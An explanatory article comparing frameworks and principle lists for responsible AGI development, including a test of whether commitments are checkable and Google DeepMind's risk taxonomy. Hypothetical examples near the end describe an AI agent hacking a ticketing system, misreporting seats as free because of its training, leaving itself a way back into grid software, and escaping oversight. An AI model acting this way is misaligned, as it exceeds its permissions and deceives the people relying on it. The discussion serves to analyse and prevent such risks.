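# Dimensions and frameworks for responsible development of artificial general intelligence

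## What is responsible AGI development, and when is a dimension operational?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build it. "Responsible AGI development" has no official definition, but it loosely means building AGI without severe harm and in a way that benefits people beyond its builders. Google DeepMind's *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) discusses readiness, early risk assessment and collaboration with other researchers. Most of it is about people misusing AI and about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. OpenAI's 2018 Charter first addresses the wide sharing of benefits, then safety.

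Such statements divide the subject into dimensions, including security, accountability and the sharing of benefits. A framework is any document that sets out dimensions or makes rules for them. A dimension is operational if it requires someone to do something that an outsider could check. Checking is difficult partly because many promises depend on what the term AGI means.

### What counts as AGI

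Google DeepMind defines AGI by cognitive tasks, while OpenAI's Charter defines it economically, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's definition requires only that a system match humans, and it includes mental tasks that nobody is paid to do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), also from Google DeepMind, point to a less obvious difference in *Position*. A system produces economic value only when somebody puts it to work, so one that could do most jobs but is kept in the laboratory by law or caution might not count as AGI under OpenAI's wording. Morris and colleagues would rather judge a system by what it can do.

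Morris and colleagues propose their own scale. Level 1, "Emerging", means doing as well as an unskilled human or somewhat better, and the higher levels compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. At level 2, "Competent", a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Level 3, "Expert", raises the threshold to the 90th percentile, and level 4, "Exceptional", to the 99th. Morris and colleagues match many existing definitions of AGI to level 2 and the one in OpenAI's Charter to level 4. A duty that begins "at AGI" would therefore begin two levels later under the Charter's definition than under those at level 2. They expect economic disruption and job displacement at level 3, between the two.

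Even researchers at Google DeepMind have not settled on a threshold for AGI. Morris and colleagues decline to set the share of tasks that a system must pass, though they guess that it will be very high and probably not 100%. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) come closer to a measurement in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, where they split general intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and propose to score a system on each against a sample of people. But their sample consists of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who are presumably easier to match on many tasks than skilled practitioners. They also report large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking).

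Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against five families of definition. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under those based on levels of capability, psychometric tests or how efficiently a system learns new skills, and under the economic definitions it could not be settled without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Models have improved so much since then that some of the verdicts may have changed, but the families would still measure different things.

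This became a practical question in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. According to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, test or threshold. No generally accepted test exists. Others think AGI arrived years earlier. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that it arrived when machines acquired language.

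Disagreement over what counts as AGI does little harm until someone's rights or duties depend on the answer. For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the companies' attempts to make that condition workable. The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too loose for a contract. The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, AGI would require systems able to generate the maximum profits due to early investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder, summarising the same report, describes the profit figure as an addition to a test of outperforming humans at most commercially valuable work. In October 2025, the companies added an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

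OpenAI and Microsoft both had strong reasons to want certainty, but in April 2026 they seem to have given up on a test for AGI and settled on dates, after trying a sum of money and then a panel. OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 and that payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, so the end of the AGI clause is Willison's inference. Brockman has since supported that inference, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), by telling journalists in September that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level idea.

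A safety promise that depends on AGI has the same weakness, and there is usually no business partner to insist on a clearer test. The Charter contains one such promise, to stop competing with a responsible project that comes close to AGI first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, shows how much a plan can depend on the definition of AGI. It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. In wargames in 2024, participants' policy advice also varied dramatically with their definition of AGI and the warning time they assumed.

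Sarma and colleagues add a reason not to wait for agreement on what AGI is. A system that meets no definition of AGI could still help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Several leading developers have therefore written safety policies that address specific dangerous abilities, and those policies can work without an agreed definition.

### Four kinds of document

Documents that make promises about advanced AI differ greatly in how binding they are. A principles document, such as the Charter, is a developer's or group's public statement of aims. It binds only the organisation that issues it, and mostly through conscience and reputation, since outsiders can seldom enforce an aim as broad as benefiting humanity. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) reports that more than 20 firms had published principles, guidelines or policies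 on responsible AI by 2019, and that such high-level principles are often vague and open to many interpretations.

A safety framework is narrower. It is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are prominent examples. The developer's staff have to follow the framework, so it can affect decisions about training and release that a statement of aims does not. The developer can normally rewrite it, unless a law limits this.

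Non-profits and research groups outside the companies write scorecards. They choose criteria and grade developers on what they have published, as the Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. Scorecards are not binding, so they can influence developers only through embarrassment or through the customers, investors and lawmakers who read them.

Laws bind every developer they cover, whether or not it agrees, and usually carry penalties. The European Union's AI Act is a leading example. Public agreements can be worded similarly, but they bind only those who sign, and their force is mostly political rather than legal. Some are between governments. In others, companies make commitments at a government's invitation, as several did at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

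The same sentence can have different effects depending on the document it appears in. "We will test models before release" is an aspiration in a principles document and an instruction to employees in a safety framework. It might earn points on a scorecard. A regulator can enforce it only when it appears in a statute.

### The five-part test

The force of a document does not settle whether anyone can check its content. Legislators can write "appropriate measures" into a statute and leave everyone guessing, while a company can put an exact number into a voluntary policy. For judging content, this reference has a yardstick of its own, the five-part test. A dimension is operational if its wording answers five questions well enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer has done what it promised:

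1. What observable condition triggers the duty?
2. What must the developer then do?
3. How does anyone measure whether it has done so?
4. Who decides, and who checks the decision?
5. What follows if the developer misses the duty or rewrites it?

The test builds on earlier work about turning principles into practice. Schiff and colleagues wanted a framework to be broad, operationalizable, flexible, iterative, guided and participatory. They called a framework operationalizable if its users could turn a goal into specific actions and decisions, assign each one to a stage of an AI system's life cycle, and identify the people accountable for it, from engineers to executives. They insisted on accountable people because of the "many hands" problem. Engineers may see their job as the quality of one product and managers may see theirs as revenue, so no one takes responsibility for the wider harm.

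Schiff and colleagues wrote mainly for organisations that wanted help carrying out their own principles. An outsider deciding whether to believe a developer needs more than that, so the five-part test also requires an observable trigger, a checker separate from the decider, and a consequence. These requirements bring it closer to the audit that Aguilera Briones proposes for definitions of AGI, which covers who wrote a definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise it. On this argument, a company's interest in the answer makes its threshold less suitable as a public standard, though not necessarily wrong.

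Even with a good test, a usable measure has to specify the testing procedure as well as the score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments and must work out the goal themselves. According to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. If a developer had promised extra precautions for any model scoring above 80%, the second result would have triggered them but the first would not.

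The five-part test is narrower than Schiff and colleagues' list. Covering many kinds of harm and consulting the people affected don't count towards passing, and a framework could pass on one small matter while ignoring everything else. Schiff and colleagues' wish for flexibility is also in tension with the test's question about consequences. They are right that rules have to change as systems change, and the test allows revisions. But it matters whether the developer has to do anything to revise a promise, such as give public notice, state its reasons or get somebody else's consent.

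### One aim and one rule

The Charter includes a commitment to use any influence over AGI's deployment "for the benefit of all". By contrast, a hypothetical developer might promise not to release a model until outside specialists have spent 300 hours trying to get past its safeguards against biological weapons and have obtained usable help on at most one of 50 set tasks.

| Question | "Benefit of all" | No release until the safeguards pass |
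|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Influence over the deployment of AGI, so it depends on what counts as AGI | A planned release, which becomes public when it happens |
| Required action | Unclear: free access, low prices and holding a model back could all qualify | Hold the model back until it passes |
| Measure | None | At most one success on 50 tasks after 300 hours of attempts |
| Decider and checker | None beyond OpenAI itself | Specialists run the test, but it is unclear who picks them, who declares a pass and who sees the results |
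| Consequence | None | None |

The aim meets almost none of these criteria. One developer could give its model away and another could restrict access to its own, and both could sincerely claim to serve everyone. Employees and critics can still hold the company to the aim in argument, and it may help the company decide which rules to write. Schiff and colleagues also acknowledge that a firm with vague principles may still be working out the details, or may have published them elsewhere.

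The rule does much better, but it is clear on only three of the five questions. The developer could still choose friendly testers, keep a bad result private, or delete the promise the week before a launch. Perhaps three more sentences would fix it. One would name the executive who approves the release. Another would require the developer to give the full results to an outside body that is free to publish them. The last would commit the developer to withdraw any model it released without a pass, and to give 60 days' public notice, with reasons, before changing the rule.

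The rule's trigger also leaves a gap, because a developer can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the rule requires nothing during that time. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, and when it is in wide use. They argue that safety and security measures should be tied to the capability itself. A stricter rule would apply based on what the model can do in testing, regardless of any release plans.

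Even the repaired rule might be bad. Three hundred hours may be far too few, or biological weapons may be the wrong thing to worry about for that model. The $100 billion profit test was exact but still a poor sign of general intelligence, since a company might earn that much from a narrow product and a very general system might earn nothing. Thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model have a similar problem. Sarma and colleagues grant that regulators can observe such inputs comparatively easily, but call the thresholds crude because the same amount of computing does not always produce the same ability, developers can aim to stay just under the line, and the key figures are often secret.

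A harmful promise can also pass the five-part test. For example, a promise to release every model within 30 days of finishing its training, whatever the safety tests found, would pass all five parts if the developer appointed an independent auditor to check the dates and paid a fine for each late release.

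## Which dimensions have been proposed as the core?

Nobody has the authority to decide which dimensions are core to responsible AGI development, so there are many competing lists. Social scientists, AI researchers, companies and a British charity have all written one. Many of the differences come from how the lists were written. For example, a list that nearly everyone at a conference must support will probably be vaguer than one a single company writes for its own models.

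### Lists from public debate and expert consensus

One influential list comes from outside AI. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) define responsible innovation as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship of science and innovation". They began with questions that people tend to raise in public debates about new technologies, such as who will benefit, who is in control and who will take responsibility if things go wrong. From these they developed four dimensions:

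- Anticipation means asking "what if" questions early, including about effects that nobody intends.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and institutions examine their own assumptions and motives, and remember that other people may not share them.
- Inclusion means bringing the public and other affected groups into the discussion.
- Responsiveness means being able to change direction when circumstances change or when the public turns out to want something else.

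It would be hard to prove that a company lacked any of these. But Stilgoe and colleagues also describe a project whose funders turned them into conditions the team had to meet. SPICE was a British study of whether spraying particles into the stratosphere could cool the planet. Its engineers wanted to test the equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon about a kilometre above the ground. The research councils funding the project first required the team to satisfy an independent panel on five criteria: acceptable risks, compliance with regulations, clear communication of the project's purpose, a plan for reviewing its possible applications and impacts, and a way of finding out what the public and other interested groups thought.

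In June 2011, the panel accepted the team's work on risks and regulations and asked for more on the other three criteria. The councils postponed the test. The project's leader cancelled it in 2012, partly because a patent application raised a conflict of interest.

This procedure meets most of the five-part test. The planned flight was the trigger, the team had to submit evidence, the panel and the councils had named roles, and a poor result meant no flight. The measure was weaker, since people can disagree about whether communication is clear. The procedure worked because the councils controlled the money. A company that pays for its own models has no outside funder, so a regulator or an independent board would have to fill that role.

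AI researchers produced their own list in January 2017, when the Future of Life Institute invited more than 100 people to a conference at Asilomar, California. The organisers collected proposals from earlier reports, asked the attendees to revise them, and kept the 23 principles that at least 90% supported. These fall into three groups. The principles on research cover matters such as funding and cooperation between teams. Those on ethics and values include safety, human control, shared prosperity and being able to find out why a system caused harm. The longer-term principles include strict controls on AI systems that improve themselves. In all, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI.

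A 90% rule favours wording that few people can object to. The "race avoidance" principle, for instance, is that teams should cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety, but it doesn't define what counts as cutting corners. One of the more checkable principles is that investment in AI should come with funding for research on making it beneficial. It doesn't set the share of investment that should go to this research, so a company that spends a few thousand dollars on it complies as fully as one that spends a billion. If the principle did set a share, a developer's accounts could show whether it had complied.

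### What OpenAI kept, added and dropped

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, after two years of refining its strategy with comments from people inside and outside the company. The Charter has four headings:

- Under "broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone, to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It calls its duty to humanity its primary one.
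- Under "long-term safety", it promises to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to stop competing with a responsible project that comes close to AGI first.
- Under "technical leadership", it aims to stay at the cutting edge, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.
- Under "cooperative orientation", it promises to work with other institutions and provide public goods. These included most of its research at the time, though OpenAI expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew.

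Technical leadership is an odd responsibility, because any ambitious company would want it anyway. OpenAI argues that a developer can't shape a technology from far behind the leaders. That may be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, they produce the race that OpenAI warns against under "long-term safety".

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a new list under his own name. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) keeps the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity but has five different headings. "Democratization" means resisting the concentration of power and making key decisions about AI through democratic processes, not only in laboratories. "Empowerment" means giving users wide freedom while limiting harm. For "universal prosperity", Altman wants cheap AI for everyone, much more computing infrastructure, and perhaps new economic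 models from governments. "Resilience" means working with governments and other companies on new dangers, such as AI that makes it easier to create a pathogen. "Adaptability" means changing OpenAI's positions as it learns more.

Safety no longer has its own heading. Altman puts cooperation and technical work against misalignment under resilience, and treats preventing catastrophic harm as a limit on empowerment. Technical leadership is no longer an aim, although Altman defends buying huge amounts of computing power as a route to shared prosperity. The new text omits the Charter's definition of AGI, its primary duty to humanity, its promise about conflicts of interest and its promise to stop competing. The main additions are users' freedom, democratic decision-making, society's defences against biological and cyber threats, and openness to revision.

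heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the change as a shift from the safety and long-term risks of AGI towards power, prosperity and the effects AI is already having. This seems right as a matter of emphasis, since Altman mentions AGI only twice and never defines it. OpenAI's concern about power is older than the coverage suggests, however, because the Charter already opposed undue concentration. What has changed is its prominence. heise suggests that the new prominence could be a response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation, and points out that OpenAI has itself become one of the most powerful companies in the industry.

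Altman doesn't mention the Charter, so it is unclear which of its promises OpenAI still considers binding. This fits badly with his promise, under adaptability, to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, because readers have to compare the two texts to see what was dropped. His one example of a possible future change is that OpenAI might have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, but he doesn't say who would decide that or on what evidence.

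By June, OpenAI (2026) had repeated the five headings in its public policy agenda, but without the promise of transparency about changes or the example. The agenda is more concrete about law. It supports state laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting, whistleblower protection and enforceable accountability. Accountability is not among the five headings, so OpenAI is clearer about it in its recommendations to legislators than in its own principles.

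### What the research literature can supply

Raman and colleagues took a more systematic approach. In *Navigating artificial general intelligence development* (2025), published in *Scientific Reports*, they draw five "pathways" from a review of academic literature:

1. societal integration, which includes public adoption and policy;
2. technological advancement, which includes applications and scalability;
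3. explainability, or making AGI's decisions easier to understand;
4. cognitive and ethical considerations, including accountability;
5. brain-inspired systems, which use models of the human brain to improve AGI.

They used PRISMA, a standard way of searching and screening publications and reporting the process, and a topic-modelling program called BERTopic. BERTopic usually uses a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, so that documents with similar meanings are close together. It then compresses these lists, groups nearby documents into clusters, and scores words to find those that distinguish each cluster. A word's score is the number of times it appears in the cluster multiplied by log(1 + A/f), where A is the average number of words per cluster and f is the number of times the word appears in all clusters combined.

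Suppose the average cluster contains 10,000 words. If "brain" appears 200 times in one cluster and 250 times overall, its score in that cluster is about 743. If "model" appears 400 times in the same cluster but 5,000 times overall, its score is about 439. "Brain" ranks higher even though it appears half as often in the cluster. A researcher might reasonably label the cluster "brain-inspired systems".

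This procedure doesn't measure how much a topic matters. A cluster grows when more people write about its subject, perhaps because grants are available or the subject is fashionable. A serious danger that few academics study might not form a cluster at all. The results include building AGI to resemble a brain, a research strategy that a developer could reject without being irresponsible, yet none of the five pathways has safety in its name. Raman and colleagues also propose strategies for fair access and for helping workers adapt. These may be good ideas, but they have to be justified on ethical or economic grounds because the clusters can't justify them.

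In *Towards AI-45° Law*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2024), from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University, argue that safety has fallen far behind capability and that developers should improve the two at the same rate. On a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, such progress would follow a 45-degree line. Developers could stray from the line within a defined range, but Yang and colleagues give no figures for it.

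The "red lines" are well below the line, where the results could be catastrophic. Yang and colleagues take five of these from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists: autonomous replication or improvement, seeking power, helping to develop weapons, cyberattacks and deception. "Yellow lines" would give early warning, and a model that crossed one would need more rigorous testing and safety measures.

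The graph is less exact than it looks because its axes have no units, and the angle of a line depends on the units. If a laboratory scored safety out of 1,000 instead of 100, the same progress would produce a line ten times as steep. Safety and capability can also improve at the same rate without being equally advanced. If a system with a capability score of 60 and a safety score of 20 gains ten points on each, it has followed the rule perfectly, but the gap is still 40 points. If Yang and colleagues are right about how far safety lags, it would need to improve faster than capability for some time to catch up.

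To put the idea into practice, they sort safety techniques into three layers. The layers are modeled on computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation," which rises from noticing associations, to predicting the effects of an intervention, to working out what would have happened otherwise. In the "approximate alignment" layer, developers fit a model to human values, for instance by training it on good answers. In the "intervenable" layer, people can follow a model's reasoning and correct it as it works. In the "reflectable" layer, the system examines its own decisions and considers what would have followed from different ones.

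Yang and colleagues also define five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy, and collaboration with people and other AI systems. The higher levels rely more on the reflectable layer. Yang and colleagues place o1-preview, a 2024 OpenAI model, at the reasoning level and in a basic form of the reflectable layer, because it did some policy and safety checks as it reasoned. This classifies the model by its developer's technique, which is only indirect evidence of how it behaves, since a system might reflect at length and still do something harmful. They leave empirical validation to future work, and their governance measures, such as treating AI safety as a global public good, are short descriptions of problems and include no rules.

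### Rules for how models behave

Microsoft's list is about the conduct of models. The company released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026 and asked for feedback (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). The 37-page draft is meant to keep meaningful human control over superintelligence (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

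Microsoft's draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and it must fail a task if it can only complete it by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

Testers can check rules like these more easily than an aim such as empowerment. They could give a model tasks that it can finish only by breaking a rule and count how often it breaks the rule. If the model passes all of 1,000 independent trials, the testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 0.3% of the time in similar conditions. But a model that performs a million such tasks a day could still fail nearly 3,000 times daily.

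The draft's scope is also narrow. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the draft applies to Microsoft's in-house models, and Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology. A customer who uses an OpenAI model through a Microsoft product would therefore need to consult OpenAI's rules on how the model should behave.

### A list that companies helped to write

The Dumfries House Principles have the widest corporate involvement of any list here. In September 2026, King Charles III invited AI leaders, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, to Dumfries House, a Scottish estate, according to Constantin (2026) in *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts talks on international affairs, then worked on a text with participants in confidential discussions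 and published it on 4 December. The foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) reports that contributors also came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and charities.

Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) gives the headline wording of the ten principles. In paraphrase, they are:

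1. Human progress depends on AI.
2. Developers of the most advanced AI should be prudent.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. Those who hold power through AI should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable where the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Safety, honesty and transparency should be part of AI's design.
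8. People should share the benefits and burdens of AI fairly.
9. AI can and should create more fulfilling work.
10. AI can and should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

The first of these requires no action, and few people would dispute most of the others. The five-page full text is more specific in places. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a human must make any decision to kill or convict someone, or to deny someone care or freedom. Thesis9, citing Politico, reports another provision that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI is involved in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health and justice. These protections differ. If a hospital lets an AI system refuse treatment and has a doctor hear complaints, patients can appeal, but the AI system still makes the initial decision.

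Press coverage has also blurred the difference between accountability and control. The fifth principle requires human accountability where the stakes are "ultimate". ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) presents this as a requirement that humans always be in control. A bank's chief executive can be accountable for a trading program that nobody could have stopped in time. Similarly, a developer might satisfy the principle as worded but fall well short of the human control that ABC News describes.

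It is unclear who has accepted the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories, and the Ditchley Foundation refers only to participants and contributors. George Osborne of OpenAI said that the company welcomed the principles, which is weaker than promising to follow them. A company caught breaking a principle could reply that it had never agreed to it. According to Thesis9, nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow the principles.

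The list reflects its host as well as its corporate participants. The King has campaigned on the environment for decades, and the text covers AI's use of energy, water and land. The estate's announcement, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), describes the principles as recognising the importance of "the wisdom of the natural world". None of the other lists here gives the environment its own principle.

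### How much of each list an outsider could check

A fair way to rate the lists is by the provision in each that is easiest to check, since a long document may contain one firm promise among many aims.

| List | Most checkable provision | Parts of the five-part test that it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation | None in the four dimensions themselves | None, though the SPICE procedure answers all but the measure |
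| Asilomar principles | Fund research on beneficial AI alongside investment in AI | Trigger and action |
| OpenAI Charter | Stop competing with a responsible project that nears AGI first | Trigger, loosely, and action |
| OpenAI's five principles | Disclose when, how and why the principles change | Trigger, action and measure |
| Five pathways | None | None |
| AI-45° proposal | Test models more rigorously beyond a yellow line | Action, loosely, since nobody has set the line |
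| Microsoft's draft code | A model accepts being shut down | Trigger, action and measure |
| Dumfries House Principles | A human decides whether to deny someone care or freedom | Trigger and action |

The ratings are generous, because most of the provisions on each list would rate lower. None of these provisions lets an outsider impose a penalty, and SPICE did better only because its funders could block the test. Some who welcomed the Dumfries House Principles seem to agree that more is needed. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said in the Ditchley Foundation's announcement that putting the principles into practice means being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, monitoring the system as it changes, and being equipped to intervene. According to Thesis9, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the BBC that companies cannot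 go on acting as though they alone decide what happens.

### Where the lists agree, and where only the words do

In the table below, "yes" means that a list gives a matter its own heading, layer, governance measure or numbered principle. A dash means that it doesn't, though the text may mention it elsewhere. The table omits Microsoft's code because it sets rules for models, while the other lists mostly concern the people and organisations that build or govern them.

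| Dimension | Responsible innovation | Asilomar | OpenAI Charter | OpenAI's five principles | Five pathways | AI-45° | Dumfries House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseeing or preventing harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Sharing benefits | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Human control or accountability | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Openness or explainability | – | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
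| Checks on power | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Pace or caution | – | Yes | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| A say for outsiders | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Changing course | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Environment | – | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Nearly all of the seven lists include harm, and four include shared benefits. Both of OpenAI's lists are among those four, which is unsurprising because OpenAI says it is building AGI for the expected benefits. The AI-45° proposal also comes from a laboratory that develops AI models, but it has no heading for shared benefits.

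The empty last row is more worrying, because whoever steals a model can run it without its developer's safeguards, so most other safety measures depend on preventing theft. The Asilomar principle on safety asks for systems that are secure as well as safe, and Yang and colleagues list model theft as a threat. But these are passing mentions, and someone who planned a safety programme from the lists' headings alone could easily leave out protection against theft.

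Frameworks can also use the same word for different duties. Raman and colleagues use "transparency" to mean understanding how an AI system reaches its decisions, while Altman uses it to mean OpenAI's openness about changes to its principles. A company could therefore make its model's reasoning easy to follow but keep its safety tests secret, or do the reverse.

The two proposals also differ on who can change a project's course. Stilgoe and colleagues want both new evidence and the public's values to be able to redirect a project. Under adaptability as Altman describes it, OpenAI updates its own positions as it learns, and nobody outside the company has a defined part in the process. Only the first approach could stop a project that its own engineers still wanted to continue.

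"Safety" may be the most loosely defined term. It can refer to a model that pursues the right goals, a model that accepts being switched off, or a society that can withstand an attack made with AI. Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others, so it makes sense to sort the dangers by cause, as Google DeepMind does when it separates misuse from misalignment.

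## How does Google DeepMind divide up the risks of AGI?

Google DeepMind's scheme comes mainly from two papers. Morris and colleagues (2023) propose scales for how capable an AI system is and how much freedom people give it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the dangers by who or what causes them and sets out ways to prevent the worst ones.

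### Capability and autonomy

Morris and colleagues measure capability by how well a system does a task compared with people (performance) and by the range of tasks it does that well (generality). A narrow system has a clearly defined job, while a general one handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new skills. The table completes the scale described earlier by adding levels 0 and 5 and some of their examples.

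| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator | Online marketplace for human piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based program | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None in 2023 |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None in 2023 |
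| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, for chess | None in 2023 |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, for protein structures | None in 2023 |

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most tasks, so it can be much better at some of them. ChatGPT was at level 1 overall in 2023, although it wrote short essays at level 2. A system that became strong at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning could be dangerous even at a low overall level. Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark for assigning the levels, so their ratings of example systems are approximate.

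Autonomy has a separate scale, with different risks at each level:

- At level 0, people do everything themselves.
- At level 1, AI is a tool for small parts of a task, and people may lose skills by relying on it.
- At level 2, AI is a consultant that does substantial work when someone asks, and people may trust it too much.
- At level 3, AI is a collaborator that sets goals and shares work with people as an equal. People may become attached to it as if it were human.
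- At level 4, AI is an expert that leads the work while people guide it, which could displace labour on a mass scale.
- At level 5, AI is an agent that acts alone. The risks include misalignment and concentration of power.

Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but people still choose how much to allow. Suppose a model can find and repair flaws in the software that runs a power grid. If it works as a consultant, an engineer asks for a repair, reads it and installs it. The main danger is that the engineer approves a bad repair without checking it properly. If the same model works as an agent, it might rewrite the software at hundreds of substations overnight. A bad repair could then cause blackouts before anyone had read it, and a misaligned model could leave itself a way back in. The model's score on a capability test would be the same in both cases, so a safety rule based only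 on that score would not account for the difference in risk.

### Four causes of harm

Shah and colleagues limit themselves to severe harm, meaning incidents that would significantly harm humanity. For most lesser risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for problems and then fix them. They think severe harm needs precautions in advance, because nobody can afford to wait for it to happen. They have level 4 systems in mind, and they describe four areas of risk:

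- **Misuse** is when a user deliberately gets an AI system to cause harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Misalignment** is when the AI system itself knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes** are when the system causes harm without knowing that it will, usually because the world is complicated. Dragan and colleagues call these "accidents" in the company's announcement of the paper.
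- **Structural risks** come from the interactions of many people, organisations or AI systems. Changing one person's behaviour or one system's design would not have prevented the harm.

Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI system asked to book cinema tickets that hacks into the ticketing system to get seats other people already have. This is misalignment, because nobody asked it to hack. If the user had asked it to, it would be misuse. If the website had wrongly listed the seats as free, it would be a mistake. If everyone's AI systems bought up tickets within seconds, so that people without an AI system could never go to a popular film, the problem would be structural.

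Whether a harm counts as a mistake or misalignment depends on what the system "knows". Shah and colleagues use the word very broadly, to cover any reason for the harm that is present in the system or its training, even if the system couldn't put it into words. Suppose the website marks the seats as taken, but the system has learned to disregard the marks because training rewarded it for every completed booking. It might then report that the seats had looked free. This is a borderline case, but it counts as misalignment under their definition because the cause lies in the training. The distinction is useful here because a more accurate website wouldn't solve the problem, but better training might.

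Loss of control, which many reports treat as a single danger, falls into three of the areas. Shah and colleagues would treat it as misuse if someone deliberately set an AI system loose, as misalignment if a system escaped oversight on its own, and as a structural risk if people gradually handed over so many decisions that they no longer had much say. They would separate these cases because each calls for a different remedy.

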